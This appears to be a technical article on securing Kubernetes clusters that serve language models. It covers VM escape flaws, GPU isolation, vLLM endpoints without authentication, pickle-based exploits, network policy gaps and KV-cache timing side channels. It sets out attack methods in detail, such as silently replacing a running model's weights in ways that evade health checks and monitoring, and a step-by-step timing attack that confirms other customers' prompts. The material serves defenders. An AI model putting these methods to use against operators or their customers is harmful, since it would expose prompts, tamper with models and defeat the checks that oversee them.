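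Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found it after the hosting company Vercel offered up to $1 million in prizes for breaking out of its sandboxes, which are Firecracker virtual machines on physical Amazon servers. Yibelo (2026) reports in *PwnEscape* that the search took three days and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the source analysis under human direction.

The evidence for its effects comes from two different settings:

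| Effect | Where it was shown |
| --- | --- |
| Reading the host's kernel memory, about 32 bytes per packet, for as long as the guest keeps sending | Vercel's live sandboxes, confirmed by Vercel |
| Crashing the host and every virtual machine on it, with two packets | The researcher's own machines |
| Running programs as root on the host | The researcher's own machines |

Yibelo told reporters that the last result was "not a claim of root command execution in any vendor's production environment". But the laboratory machines copied Vercel's setup, so the result is a reasonable guide to what a determined attacker could have done. OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) describes a follow-up on escaping from Firecracker, which again ended with root on the host.

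The leak on its own is a poor way to steal a model. At 32 bytes per packet, 14 gigabytes of weights would take more than 400 million packets, even if the attacker could choose what to read. An access token or a fragment of a prompt would take only a few. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), Vercel had seen no reports of anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data, and nobody had reported a real attack.

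The Linux maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. To exploit it, an attacker must already control code inside a virtual machine on the host. A supplier has that control by design, and an intruder can get it by taking over a model server. The fix makes the kernel reject checksum positions inside the header. Its author, Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat, calls it defence in depth and does not present it as a complete repair. Operators have to update the host's kernel, because updating the pod's virtual machine does not fix the flaw.

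A flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, became public a month later. It affects only hosts with AMD processors that offer nested virtualization. When a nested virtual machine was reset, KVM could keep using a page of memory that the kernel had already released, and the outer virtual machine could fill that page with its own map of the host's memory. *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers at Terra Security read about 127 gigabytes of memory from a live server at the hosting company DigitalOcean. They tested writing only on their own machine, where they changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory.

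The Linux kernel's team rates the severity of the KVM flaw at 8.8, while Red Hat's preliminary score is 5.6 because Red Hat counted only the risk of a crash. The read of DigitalOcean's live memory supports the higher score for any shared host. An operator who runs Kata on AMD servers can update the kernel or turn off nested virtualization, which a model-serving pod doesn't need because it has no reason to start its own virtual machines.

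When a customer's pod runs in a virtual machine nested inside a rented one, the pod's author would have to break out into the rented machine before attacking the provider's host this way. But the provider must offer nested virtualization for this to work, so the extra boundary around the pod adds some risk to the boundary around the customer.

Both flaws show that a virtual machine is a stronger boundary than a container, but not an absolute one. If an attacker in a virtual machine uses a kernel flaw that any container could use, such as Copy Fail, the exploit compromises only the pod's own kernel. To escape, the attacker has to find a flaw in the smaller part of the host that a virtual machine can reach.

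### Sharing one GPU

A runtime separates pods on the CPU and in system memory. If two pods share a GPU, their separation there depends on how the operator divides the GPU.

Time-slicing lets several pods take turns on one GPU and needs no special hardware. The operator configures the device plugin or the DRA driver to advertise each GPU several times, and the scheduler places a pod in each slot. AWS warns that time-slicing gives no memory or compute isolation between the pods. The driver normally gives each program its own GPU address space, so one customer's server cannot read another's data just by requesting it. But one pod can use up the memory or computing time, and a serious error in one can stop the others. By default, vLLM claims most of the GPU's memory when it starts, so two vLLM servers may not run together on one GPU without changes.

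AWS recommends time-slicing for uses such as inference services that sit idle between requests. This is sensible when one company runs several small models, but it is also tempting to share idle servers between different customers, where the lack of isolation matters most.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a feature of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, divides the chip into as many as seven instances. Each has its own computing units, share of memory and path to that memory. A pod in one instance cannot use up another instance's memory, and most faults stay within the instance. On AWS, the P-family machines and the newer g7 and g7e types support MIG.

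| | GPU memory | Computing time | NVIDIA driver, with ordinary containers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-slicing | One pool that any pod can exhaust | Pods take turns | Shared |
| MIG | A fixed share for each pod | Dedicated units | Shared |
| A whole GPU for each pod | The whole GPU's memory | The whole GPU | Shared |

The table's last column is the main argument against using MIG between hostile tenants. Pods on separate MIG instances, or even on separate GPUs in one machine, share a kernel driver and the toolkit that prepares their containers. An attacker with an exploit for either would not need to cross the GPU's partitions. MIG instances also share some parts of the chip, including a cache of address translations that two cooperating programs can use to pass signals. This channel matters to a company that must stop a compromised program from sending data out, but it does not let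 one tenant read another's weights.

With MIG, the hardware enforces the limits on memory and computing units, which makes them much harder to defeat than software scheduling. Most of the serious escapes published so far went through the toolkit or the kernel, and none of those described here broke the MIG partitions. The CNCF calls for hardware-enforced isolation between tenants on shared GPUs, which MIG provides on the GPU but cannot provide on the host.

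An operator can combine MIG with virtual machines by using NVIDIA's virtual GPU software to assign a single MIG instance to each virtual machine. Each tenant then has its own kernel and its own copy of the driver. However, part of NVIDIA's software runs on the host to manage the sharing, and tenants' virtual machines can send it requests. Passing a whole GPU through to each virtual machine avoids the need for this host software, but a small model may leave most of the GPU idle.

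For teams within one company, MIG with ordinary containers and promptly applied updates is a reasonable choice. A platform that runs strangers' code needs at least a virtual machine around each tenant. If neighbouring tenants have valuable model weights, it also needs to pass a whole GPU through to each virtual machine. The platform must clear the GPU's memory before giving the device to another tenant, since partitioning separates only tenants that use the GPU at the same time.

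## The model server's own network interfaces

The barriers between pods on a GPU machine do not stop network requests to a port the model server opened. vLLM listens for prompts on port 8000, and in some configurations it also accepts commands there to stop the server or replace its weights. These requests do not pass through the Kubernetes API server, so RBAC rules and admission policies do not apply to them and the audit log does not record them.

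### What the API key covers

An operator can start vLLM with an API key to authenticate callers. According to *Security*, vLLM's guide for operators, the server checks the key only on paths that begin with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`. It answers requests to all other paths on the port without checking for a key.

| Endpoint | Needs the key | When it exists | Effect of a request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
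| `/v1/chat/completions` | Yes | By default | Generates an answer |
| `/v1/load_lora_adapter` | Yes | If the operator allows adapters to be loaded at runtime | Adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour |
| `/invocations` | No | By default | Generates an answer, using the same functions as the `/v1` endpoints |
| `/tokenize`, `/version`, `/load` | No | By default | Splits text into tokens, or reports the software version or current load |
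| `/pause` | No | In development mode | Stops generation for every customer |
| `/update_weights` | No | In development mode | Replaces weights in the running model |
| `/collective_rpc` | No | In development mode | Runs any method of the inference engine |

Someone without a key can therefore use the model through `/invocations`. The keys also do not separate customers from administrators, because vLLM accepts any configured key for any protected path. If runtime adapter loading is on, a customer whose key is meant for chat can load an adapter.

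vLLM's documentation is inconsistent about `/pause` and `/update_weights`. The security guide lists them among the endpoints that stay open on any server that generates text, separately from the development endpoints. But vLLM's *Weight Transfer* states that the weight-transfer endpoints require the environment variable `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1`, as does vLLM (2026) in a post about using the server for reinforcement learning. The source code of version 0.16.0 supports them. In that version, vLLM leaves out the whole group, including `/pause`, unless the variable is set. An operator can check a particular server by requesting `/is_paused`, a harmless endpoint in the same group.

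The key has also failed on paths it was supposed to protect. In CVE-2026-48746, which became public in June 2026, the code that checked the key and the code that chose the endpoint worked out the request's path differently, so an attacker could send a malformed request that the key check treated as exempt but that still reached a protected endpoint. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) scores the flaw 9.1 out of 10 and lists versions from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0 as affected. The security company X41 found it in a source code audit. Products that include vLLM inherited the flaw, and NVD's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists Red Hat's AI Inference Server 3.2 and OpenShift AI among them. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50144* (2026), servers behind a standards-conforming web server such as nginx were not affected.

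### Replacing the model in a running pod

vLLM can take new weights while it runs because reinforcement learning depends on it. In this kind of training, the server generates answers, a separate trainer program adjusts the weights according to how good the answers were, and the server uses the new weights for the next batch. Restarting the server each time would waste minutes. The trainer instead sends a series of requests:

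1. `/init_weight_transfer_engine` sets up a channel between the trainer and the server.
2. `/start_weight_update` prepares the server for new weights.
3. `/update_weights` transfers them, in one or more batches.
4. `/finish_weight_update` completes the change and can record a version label.

The HTTP requests only describe the weights, which travel separately, often directly from one GPU to another. The trainer can first call `/pause`, which by default aborts all requests in progress but can instead let them finish or freeze them until someone calls `/resume`. An attacker who calls only `/pause` causes an outage that lasts until someone resumes the server.

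The server's own configuration for weight transfer consists of the name of a transfer method. The trainer supplies everything else in the first request, and nothing in this exchange proves that the trainer is the company's own. An attacker could therefore replace the weights under these conditions:

- the server runs in development mode with a transfer method configured;
- the attacker can reach port 8000, and the pod can exchange data with the attacker's machine;
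- the attacker has weights of the right shape, which is easy for a public model such as Mistral-7B.

Suppose an intruder in another team's pod does this to the server in the `models` namespace. The pod specification still names the approved image by its digest, mounts the weights volume read-only, and satisfies every admission rule. The files on disk still have the right hashes, but the model in GPU memory now gives the intruder's answers. Deleting the pod would restore the original model, because the replacement would load its weights from disk, but an engineer relying on these checks would see no reason to delete it.

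Little in the cluster would alert an operator that someone had replaced the model's weights. vLLM's access log may show the requests that replaced them, but vLLM's start-up code lets an operator turn the log off. The endpoint `/weight_info` returns the version label of the current weights, but the trainer chooses the label, and another endpoint can change it without changing the weights. A monitoring program could send fixed prompts and compare the answers with known ones. This would probably detect a wholesale replacement, but it could miss weights that misbehave only on rare inputs.

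Health checks are also unreliable. According to vLLM, a failed call to `/update_weights` leaves the model partly reloaded while `/health` still reports success. Because the check passes, the kubelet doesn't restart the container, and the Service keeps sending customer requests to the broken model.

Keeping development mode off removes the HTTP route but may leave one over gRPC, a protocol for calls between programs. vLLM can open a second port for gRPC if the operator asks for it. At version 0.26.0, vLLM's documentation described only a text-generation service on this port. The October 2026 edition of the guide adds a control service that can pause the engine, shut it down, or start a weight update if the operator has configured one. The gRPC port has no authentication or encryption.

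Other model servers have similar controls. SGLang, another widely used open-source server, treats its pause and weight-update endpoints as administrative and supports a separate key for them. SGLang-Omni, a related server, leaves its administrative endpoints open unless the operator sets a key. SGLang's *RL Admin Control* attributes this default to backward compatibility. NVIDIA's Dynamo, software for serving models across many machines, puts these controls on a separate server in each worker. In NVIDIA's *RL Implementation Guide*, the trainer calls the workers directly, so filtering requests at Dynamo's public frontend does not protect the workers' controls.

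### Traffic between the pods of one model

A model too large for one machine runs as several pods on different nodes, and the pods exchange intermediate results for every token they generate. Some deployments also send KV caches between pods, so that one pod can continue work that another began. vLLM's documentation describes all communication between nodes as insecure by default. The messages are unencrypted, and PyTorch, the machine-learning library that carries much of this traffic, accepts connections from anywhere without checking who is connecting. PyTorch's developers left out authorisation for performance reasons and intend these communication features only for private networks.

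An intruder who can read this traffic gets data computed from customers' prompts. One who can send messages to the pods may be able to corrupt the model's results or, if the receiving code has a flaw, run programs in the pods.

One of the open ports belongs to TCPStore, a small PyTorch service that a model's processes use to find each other and exchange settings. By default it listens on all network interfaces. vLLM may start it even when the whole model runs on one machine, so the single pod in the tutorial could have an open port that its specification does not mention. Leaving a port out of a pod specification does not close it, because Kubernetes treats the list of container ports as informational. A Service does not hide the port either, since other pods can connect directly to the pod's own address.

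Two flaws show the danger of an open internal port. Both come from pickle, a Python format for sending and storing objects. Loading a pickled object can run code the sender chose, so a program should never load one from an untrusted source.

CVE-2025-47277 is a flaw in PyNcclPipe, a vLLM component that moves KV caches between machines. The component unpickled messages from the network, so anyone who could connect to it could take over the server. *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026), in the public vulnerability database OSV, rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. It affected only servers running vLLM 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 that used PyNcclPipe with V0, vLLM's older inference engine. Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) says its products do not use this configuration by default.

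vLLM lets an operator choose a private address for this traffic, but TCPStore ignored the choice and listened on every interface. PyTorch's developers regarded this as intended behaviour, so vLLM fixed the problem on its side in version 0.8.5 by making the service listen only on the chosen address. The fix limits who can connect but does not make it safe to load pickled messages from a stranger. This matters on Kubernetes, where a pod usually has one network interface that every other pod can reach. Unless the operator restricts the cluster's network, the "private" address is open to an intruder in any pod.

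CVE-2025-30165 affected vLLM deployments in which the V0 engine split a model across several machines. The secondary machines connected to a primary one and loaded the pickled messages it sent. An attacker could therefore take over the secondary machines by compromising the primary or by redirecting traffic on the local network. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) scores the flaw 8.0. vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix it because V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0 and a fix would have required extensive changes. They advised operators to use a secure network. OSV lists 0.10.0 as the fixed version, probably because V0 was removed after 0.9.2, the last version in which it was intact. The newer V1 engine does not have this flaw.

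Many multi-machine deployments also use Ray to start and coordinate the pods. vLLM's *Security* treats a whole Ray cluster as a single trust domain, because anyone who can connect to the cluster can run code on all its nodes. One of vLLM's Ray launchers also copies environment variables from the main process to the workers on other nodes, apart from a short list of exceptions. If a company uses a Kubernetes Secret to give a Hugging Face token only to the main pod, vLLM can still pass the token to every worker. Operators can list variables that vLLM should not copy.

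### NetworkPolicy

Kubernetes' built-in way to restrict traffic between pods is the NetworkPolicy, an object that lists the connections a group of pods may accept or make. Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes* explains that a pod can accept and make any connection by default. Once a policy for incoming traffic selects a pod, the pod accepts only the connections that some policy allows. Outgoing traffic works the same way but needs its own policy type, so a policy that covers only incoming connections does not stop an attacker's program from sending out the model's weights.

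The API server stores a network policy, but the network plugin, the software that connects pods to each other, enforces it. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* requires a plugin that supports such policies. With any other plugin, the API server still accepts the policy, but the forbidden traffic continues. KubeDojo's *Module 2.3* calls such a policy "only documentation". The only reliable way to check that a policy is enforced is to try a forbidden connection from a test pod.

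This policy isolates the `models` namespace and lets in only the gateway, the program that receives customers' requests:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: only-the-gateway
  namespace: models
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Ingress", "Egress"]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: gateway
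      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: gateway
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8000
```

The empty `podSelector` near the top covers every pod in the namespace. If the policy selected pods by a label such as `app: vllm`, the thief with the stolen pipeline token could leave the label off a new pod and send the weights anywhere. The policy lists `Egress` but has no egress rules, so it blocks all outgoing connections. vLLM therefore cannot download a model at startup, but the admission policy's read-only rule already prevented that.

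The gateway rule requires both the namespace and the pod label to match. A dash before the inner `podSelector` would make them alternatives and admit every pod in the gateway's namespace. NetworkPolicies, like RBAC rules, only add permissions, so anyone who can create one in `models` can open the server to other pods.

Blocking outgoing traffic also protects against malicious customers. Some models accept images or audio, and a customer can send a link for vLLM to fetch. If the link points to an address inside the cluster, or to the cloud provider's service that gives machines their credentials, the server makes the request on the customer's behalf. vLLM has a setting that limits such links to named domains and another that stops it from following redirects. A company that serves such models has to allow some outgoing traffic, so it should turn on both settings.

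NetworkPolicy rules match addresses, ports and network protocols but not URL paths, so a program allowed to send prompts to port 8000 can also call `/invocations` or, in development mode, `/update_weights`. According to KodeKloud, NetworkPolicy also does not log what it allows or blocks, and it cannot force traffic through a gateway or restrict traffic from the pod's own node. The exception for the node keeps the kubelet's health checks working but also lets in an attacker who has taken over the node.

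### Host networking and RDMA

Fast multi-machine serving often uses connections that NetworkPolicy does not control. With host networking, for example, a pod uses its node's network directly instead of getting its own addresses. Kubernetes does not define how NetworkPolicy applies to such pods, and most network plugins treat their traffic as the node's. A default-deny policy may therefore fail to protect a model server on the host network, leaving its TCPStore port open to anything that can reach the node. A host-network pod may also bypass the policy that protects an ordinary model server on the same node.

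According to the security benchmark that Trend Micro reproduces, a container on the host's network could read traffic to and from other pods, and by default Kubernetes does not prevent users from creating one. The `baseline` Pod Security level forbids host networking.

The other arrangement is RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which network cards copy data between the memories of two machines without involving either kernel. A pod that uses RDMA typically gets a second network interface for it and keeps the ordinary one for everything else. *RDNet* (You, Seo and colleagues, 2026) points out that network plugins depend on the kernel to monitor traffic, so they cannot detect or block the machines a container contacts over RDMA. A NetworkPolicy that isolates a model server on its ordinary interface has no effect on its RDMA interface.

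The researchers demonstrated the problem with a malicious container that rapidly opened RDMA connections to a server without finishing the exchange. After 1,017 connections the server could accept no more, and the requests were invisible to the kernels on both sides. Their system, RDNet, checks each container's calls to the RDMA library and blocks the forbidden ones, with less than 5% overhead for monitoring. But it relies on containers using the standard library, so an intruder who brought different code might avoid the check.

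TLS and the kernel's IPsec, which encrypts network packets, do not cover RDMA traffic either. Slides from Netdev, a Linux networking conference, show a KV cache crossing the RDMA network between two pods unencrypted as a result. Someone who taps a cable, controls a switch or shares the network could read it. Encrypting this traffic would require support in the network card or the sending program. Companies without that support can divide the RDMA network at the switches so that different customers' machines cannot reach each other.

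### Layers for one server

Suppose the company runs its vLLM server in one pod, with ordinary networking and no RDMA. The first precaution is to leave off development mode, the gRPC port, profiling and runtime adapter loading, so that attackers cannot call the endpoints they would expose. Three further layers protect the interfaces that remain.

The gateway is a reverse proxy, such as nginx or Envoy, that forwards only requests for named paths. For a chat service, these might be `/v1/chat/completions` and `/v1/models`. The gateway needs to match whole paths, because a rule that allows everything under `/v1/` would also allow adapter loading if someone turned it on. It can also check each customer's key and limit what one request can consume. By default, vLLM allows a single request to ask for up to 16,384 answers, and the project suggests a limit such as 64 or 128 for public services.

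The default-deny policy makes the gateway hard to bypass. Without it, an intruder in any pod could connect directly to port 8000 and use all the paths the gateway blocks. The policy also blocks access to ports the gateway never handles, including TCPStore's.

With mutual TLS, the gateway and the model server each present a certificate and check the other's certificate before exchanging data. A pod with the gateway's labels can satisfy the network policy, but it cannot complete the connection without the gateway's private key. Encryption also prevents anyone who can read the traffic between the gateway and the server from seeing prompts and answers.

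| Open endpoint or port | Who could use it | Layer that closes it | Who can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `/invocations`, `/tokenize` and other paths without a key | Customers | Gateway with named paths | Anyone who takes over the gateway |
| Port 8000, reached directly | Other pods | Default-deny policy | Pods with the gateway's labels in its namespace, and the node |
| Port 8000, reached by a pod posing as the gateway | Pods with the gateway's labels in its namespace | Mutual TLS | A holder of the gateway's key |
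| TCPStore, and the KV-transfer and data-parallel ports (14579 and 29500 by default) if in use | Other pods | Default-deny policy | The node |

A model split across several pods needs an extra rule that lets those pods reach each other, which leaves their internal ports open to an intruder in any one of them. Mutual TLS on port 8000 does not protect traffic between the pods. vLLM cannot encrypt this traffic itself, and the project suggests using IPsec or a sidecar, a helper container in the same pod that does the encryption.

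Mutual TLS also complicates health checks. vLLM can require client certificates itself, but the kubelet does not present one when it sends an HTTPS health check, so the check fails and the kubelet keeps restarting the container. Instead, the company can have the kubelet check health by running a command inside the container, or have a sidecar handle the certificates and pass requests to vLLM. With a sidecar, vLLM should no longer listen on the pod's address, because other programs could use it to bypass the sidecar.

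When a pod has a sidecar, vLLM might listen on the pod's loopback address, which normally only programs inside the pod can reach. An engineer with permission to forward ports can still reach it, because Kubernetes carries the connection through the API server and the kubelet into the pod. The audit log records that the engineer opened the connection, but not the requests sent over it. vLLM can instead listen on a Unix socket, a file that programs on the same machine use to communicate, and port forwarding cannot reach it.

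## The KV cache and the assumption that replicas are interchangeable

Every replica of a model server loads the same weights, so a gateway can send a prompt to any of them and get an equally good answer. The wait can differ by several seconds, however, because each replica normally has a KV cache only for text it has processed itself. Operators therefore route requests to particular pods and copy caches between pods. These practices save a lot of GPU time, but they also give an attacker new places to look for customers' text.

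### What the cache holds

In each layer of a language model, every token has two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the model compares the newest token with the keys of all earlier tokens and combines their values according to how well each key matches. A token's key and value do not depend on later tokens, so the server can compute them once and keep them.

With standard attention, the cache needs this many bytes for each token:

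2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Heads are comparisons that run side by side within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each head's lists. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 dimensions per head and 2 bytes per number needs 327,680 bytes per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens then takes about 33 GB, more than twice the size of Mistral-7B's weights. Newer designs store less, for example by keeping only the most recent tokens in some layers.

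The server can keep these results after a request ends and reuse them for any later prompt that begins with the same text. This happens often, because chat programs resend the whole conversation with each message and agents start every request with the same long instructions. Ayoub, Harnik and colleagues' *KV-Cache Wins You Can See* reports that a server running Qwen3-32B took 4.3 seconds to produce the first token of its answer to a prompt of about 10,000 tokens, and 0.6 seconds when the same prompt was sent again.

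vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains how the server finds reusable text. It divides a prompt into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and computes a hash for each full block from the block's tokens and the hash of the block before it. Each hash therefore identifies all the text up to that point. If two prompts share their first 1,000 tokens and then differ, the later one can reuse 62 blocks, or 992 tokens. If they differ in the first word, it can reuse nothing. Blocks stay in GPU memory until the server needs the space, and vLLM discards the least recently used ones first.

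### Why an ordinary Service performs badly

A Kubernetes Service picks a pod for each new connection without regard to the prompt or the pods' caches. With eight replicas, a customer's next message has about a one-in-eight chance of reaching the replica that has the conversation in its cache. Any other replica has to process the conversation from the start, and caching it there may push out another customer's text.

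Ayoub and colleagues built a benchmark around this problem. They ran eight vLLM pods, each with two NVIDIA H100 GPUs and room in its cache for 307,328 tokens. The simulated load came from 150 business customers, each with 6,000 tokens of company information and five employees asking 1,200-token questions. The text totals 1.8 million tokens, which is 73% of the eight caches combined but nearly six times what one pod can hold. It fits only if the router keeps each customer's text on one or two pods. With random routing, the pods kept discarding and recomputing the same text.

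### The endpoint picker

The Gateway API is Kubernetes' standard set of objects for describing how traffic enters a cluster. The Gateway API Inference Extension adds routing for model servers, and Kubernetes published its version 1.0 in September 2025. An operator groups the model server pods in an InferencePool, which takes the place of the Service. Kubernetes' *Introduction* to the project describes the path of a request:

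1. The gateway uses its ordinary routing rules to match the request to an InferencePool.
2. It passes the request's details to an endpoint picker, a separate program that serves the pool.
3. The picker compares the pods, using measurements such as queue length and cache contents, and chooses one.
4. The gateway forwards the request to that pod.

The Kubernetes project defines the interface but no longer maintains a picker for production use. It moved its picker to llm-d, according to Kubernetes' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. llm-d is an open-source project for serving models across many machines, founded by Google, Red Hat, IBM Research, CoreWeave and NVIDIA. CNCF accepted it as an early-stage project in March 2026.

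llm-d's *Prefix-Cache Aware Routing* offers two methods. In the approximate one, the picker remembers where it sent earlier prompts and assumes that those pods still have the text in their caches. In the precise one, described in llm-d's *Precise Prefix Cache Routing*, each vLLM pod publishes a message whenever it stores or discards a block. The picker builds an index from block hashes to pods and scores each pod by how much of the new prompt it already holds.

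A picker that routes only by cache contents can overload one pod while the others sit idle. In a test by Red Hat, cache-aware routing found 87.4% of the requested blocks in the cache and cut the time to first token from 2,850 to 340 milliseconds, but 4,772 of the 4,776 queries went to a single pod. llm-d's current default, which Mitra, Gharaibeh and colleagues explain in *Sticky Until Saturated*, sends a request to the pod that has its text cached, unless the prompts waiting there would take too long to process (14 seconds in their tests). Beyond that limit, the picker ignores the cache and chooses by load.

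### Measured gains

On the benchmark with 150 customers, where the load rose from 3 to 60 requests per second, Ayoub and colleagues compared four ways of routing:

| Routing | Output tokens per second | Time within which 90% of requests got a first token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precise cache index | 8,730 | 0.54 seconds |
| Approximate cache record | 6,944 | 31 seconds |
| Load only | 4,429 | 95 seconds |
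| Random | 4,429 | 93 seconds |

The waiting times exaggerate the benefit for most operators. Mitra and colleagues, who also work on llm-d, call this test a stress test because the same 750 prompts repeat and the text fits in the caches only under good routing. They also tested code-writing requests with prompts of about 70,000 tokens on ten servers, where cache-aware routing handled two to three times as much load as a Kubernetes Service. With short prompts and long answers, it performed equally well or somewhat better. They ran each configuration once, so small differences are not reliable evidence.

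Some of the gain comes from better load balancing rather than from the cache. Kubernetes' *Introducing Gateway API Inference Extension* reports a test with ten Llama 2 replicas and a picker that did not yet use cached text to choose a replica. Throughput was the same as with an ordinary Service, but the slowest requests finished sooner once traffic passed about 500 requests per second.

Companies that use cache-aware routing in production also report large gains, though their waiting times fell far less than in the benchmark. *Production-Grade LLM Inference at Scale with KServe, llm-d, and vLLM* (Tang, Cabrinha and colleagues) reports that output tripled and time to first token halved at Tesla after cache-aware routing was turned on for Llama 3.1 70B on four AMD GPUs. *Kubernetes as AI Infrastructure* (Horgan and Sghiouar, 2026) reports that on Google's Vertex AI service, the share of prompt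 text served from cache rose from 35% to 70%, and time to first token fell by more than 35% for a coding model. All these figures come from companies that help to build llm-d or run it.

### Caches that leave the pod

A model server processes thousands of prompt tokens at once, which keeps the GPU's processors busy, but it generates each answer one token at a time and is then limited mostly by memory. If one pod does both, a long prompt can interrupt the answers it is generating for other users. Some operators therefore run separate prefill and decode pods. A prefill pod processes the prompt and sends the resulting KV cache to a decode pod, which generates the answer.

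NVIDIA's *Qwen3-32B KV Routing A/B*, run on 16 H200 GPUs, compares eight workers that each do both prefill and decode with a split of six prefill workers and two decode workers. The prompts average 12,000 tokens. For the 80-layer model above, the cache for one such prompt is 3.9 GB, so clusters that separate the two jobs need very fast networks.

Prefill and decode pods are not interchangeable, and each pair must run the same model version. During rollouts on earlier versions of llm-d, some requests failed because a prefill pod sent its KV cache to a decode pod with different weights. llm-d fixed this in version 0.9 by having the router pair pods that run the same model version.

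Operators can also move cache blocks from GPU memory to the machine's ordinary memory, its disks or storage that all the pods share. With 250 simultaneous users on four H100s, llm-d measured 13.9 times the throughput of a server that used GPU memory alone. The gain depends on having more active text than the GPUs can hold, so a lightly used server would benefit little. In version 0.9, a vLLM pod can also fetch blocks directly from another pod's ordinary memory.

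### Who else can now read the prompts

The picker has to read the beginning of each prompt. In Red Hat's sample configuration, the gateway streams the full text of every request to the picker, which also keeps prompt prefixes in memory so it does not have to tokenize them again. An intruder who takes over the picker can therefore read the prompts of every customer in the pool without reaching a GPU node. The picker needs the same admission and network policies as the model servers, even though it holds no weights.

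The index of block hashes is less revealing but still a risk. Someone who can read it and knows how the server computes the hashes can hash a guess at the text and look for a match, even though nobody can recover the text by reversing a strong hash. This works well for standard documents and forms with few possible entries. NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.4.0* (2026) added an option, off by default, that mixes a secret key into the hashes the router uses for tracking, so an outsider cannot compute them.

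A copy of the KV cache is as sensitive as the prompt. In most current language models, a token's key in the first layer depends only on the token and its position. Someone who has the weights can recover the text by computing that key for every token in the vocabulary and looking up the matches. Anyone can get the weights of a public model such as Llama.

The channels that carry caches between pods are usually unencrypted, as the previous section described, and a cache on disk can outlast the pod that made it. If every replica can read a shared store, an intruder in one replica may get text from all of them, not only the text that replica handles.

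### The timing attack on shared text

A customer who can only send prompts may be able to learn about other customers' text, because reused text makes an answer start sooner. The attack works in principle like this:

1. A customer sends a prompt, and the server keeps its cache.
2. The attacker sends a prompt that begins with a guess at that text, and measures the time to the first token.
3. The attacker compares this with the time for random prompts of the same length, which cannot be in the cache.
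4. If the guess is clearly faster, somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

This confirms a guess but does not by itself reveal unknown text. An attacker could try to extend a correct guess piece by piece, but each test caches the guessed text, so a second test of the same guess is fast whether or not it was right. The attacker can get around this by sending enough unrelated text to push the guess out of the cache, which *Mirage* (2026) includes in its attacker model.

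Kubernetes' own boundaries do not help here. Both customers' requests go to the same vLLM process, which handles them as it is meant to.

### Audits of commercial services

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether commercial services had this weakness. In September and October 2024 they sent prompts of 5,000 random letters to 17 providers. One account played the victim, and another sent prompts that matched the victim's for the first 95%, along with fresh random prompts for comparison. They collected 250 timings for each kind of prompt and reported caching only if the chance of seeing such a timing difference without caching was below one in 100 million.

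Researchers detected prompt caching at eight providers, and at seven of them different customers shared a cache: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, customers shared the cache of an embedding model, while the chat model tested shared its cache only within an organisation. The average precision was mostly around 0.8 (1 is perfect) when the researchers used response times to identify prompts that might be cached. Accuracy fell to chance as the shared text got shorter. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the findings.

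Gu and colleagues could not extract whole prompts because they could not reliably detect whether one more token was cached, and one wrong token ends the attack. The leak they measured would help someone check whether a specific text is cached, such as a known form with a name filled in, but it is not a practical way to read strangers' conversations.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reviews three laboratory attacks, PromptPeek, EarlyBird and InputSnatch, with reported success rates of up to 100% against unprotected vLLM and SGLang servers. Gu and colleagues doubt that EarlyBird's method of extracting prompts would work in practice. EarlyBird's test ran without network delays, relied on knowledge of what prompts usually look like, cleared the cache between measurements and needed more than 200 measurements per token.

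Most providers now share caches only within an account, but this fails when many people use one account. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, examined OpenRouter, a service that passes its users' requests on to model providers under its own credentials. In November and December 2025, three providers (Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI) kept separate accounts apart when Fahey called them directly. Through OpenRouter, prompts from one user hit the cache of another:

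- at Groq, in 100% of tests;
- at OpenAI, in 4.8%;
- at Fireworks, where the evidence was a clear difference in timing.

Groq and OpenAI also report the number of cached tokens in each response, so an attacker there would not need to measure response times. When users supplied their own provider keys through OpenRouter, the cache sharing stopped. A company that puts one gateway account in front of a hosted model can create the same problem for its own customers.

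### Attempts to hide the difference

Sharing a cache saves so much work that several research groups have tried to keep sharing it while hiding its effect on timing. The obvious method is to delay fast answers until they look like slow ones, but *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows why this can fail. When a server skips the cached part of a prompt, it starts the next requests in its queue sooner. An attacker can send a group of tiny requests just before the guess and another just after it, and detect the saved time from when those requests finish, even if the server delays its answer to the guess.

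They measured the attacker's advantage, which is the chance of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the chance of answering "cached" when it is not. The advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for always being right. On one vLLM server with realistic traffic at up to half its capacity, the advantage from a single guess was at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Random delays helped only when they were very long. Cutting the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server required an average delay of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer, depending on the length of the text.

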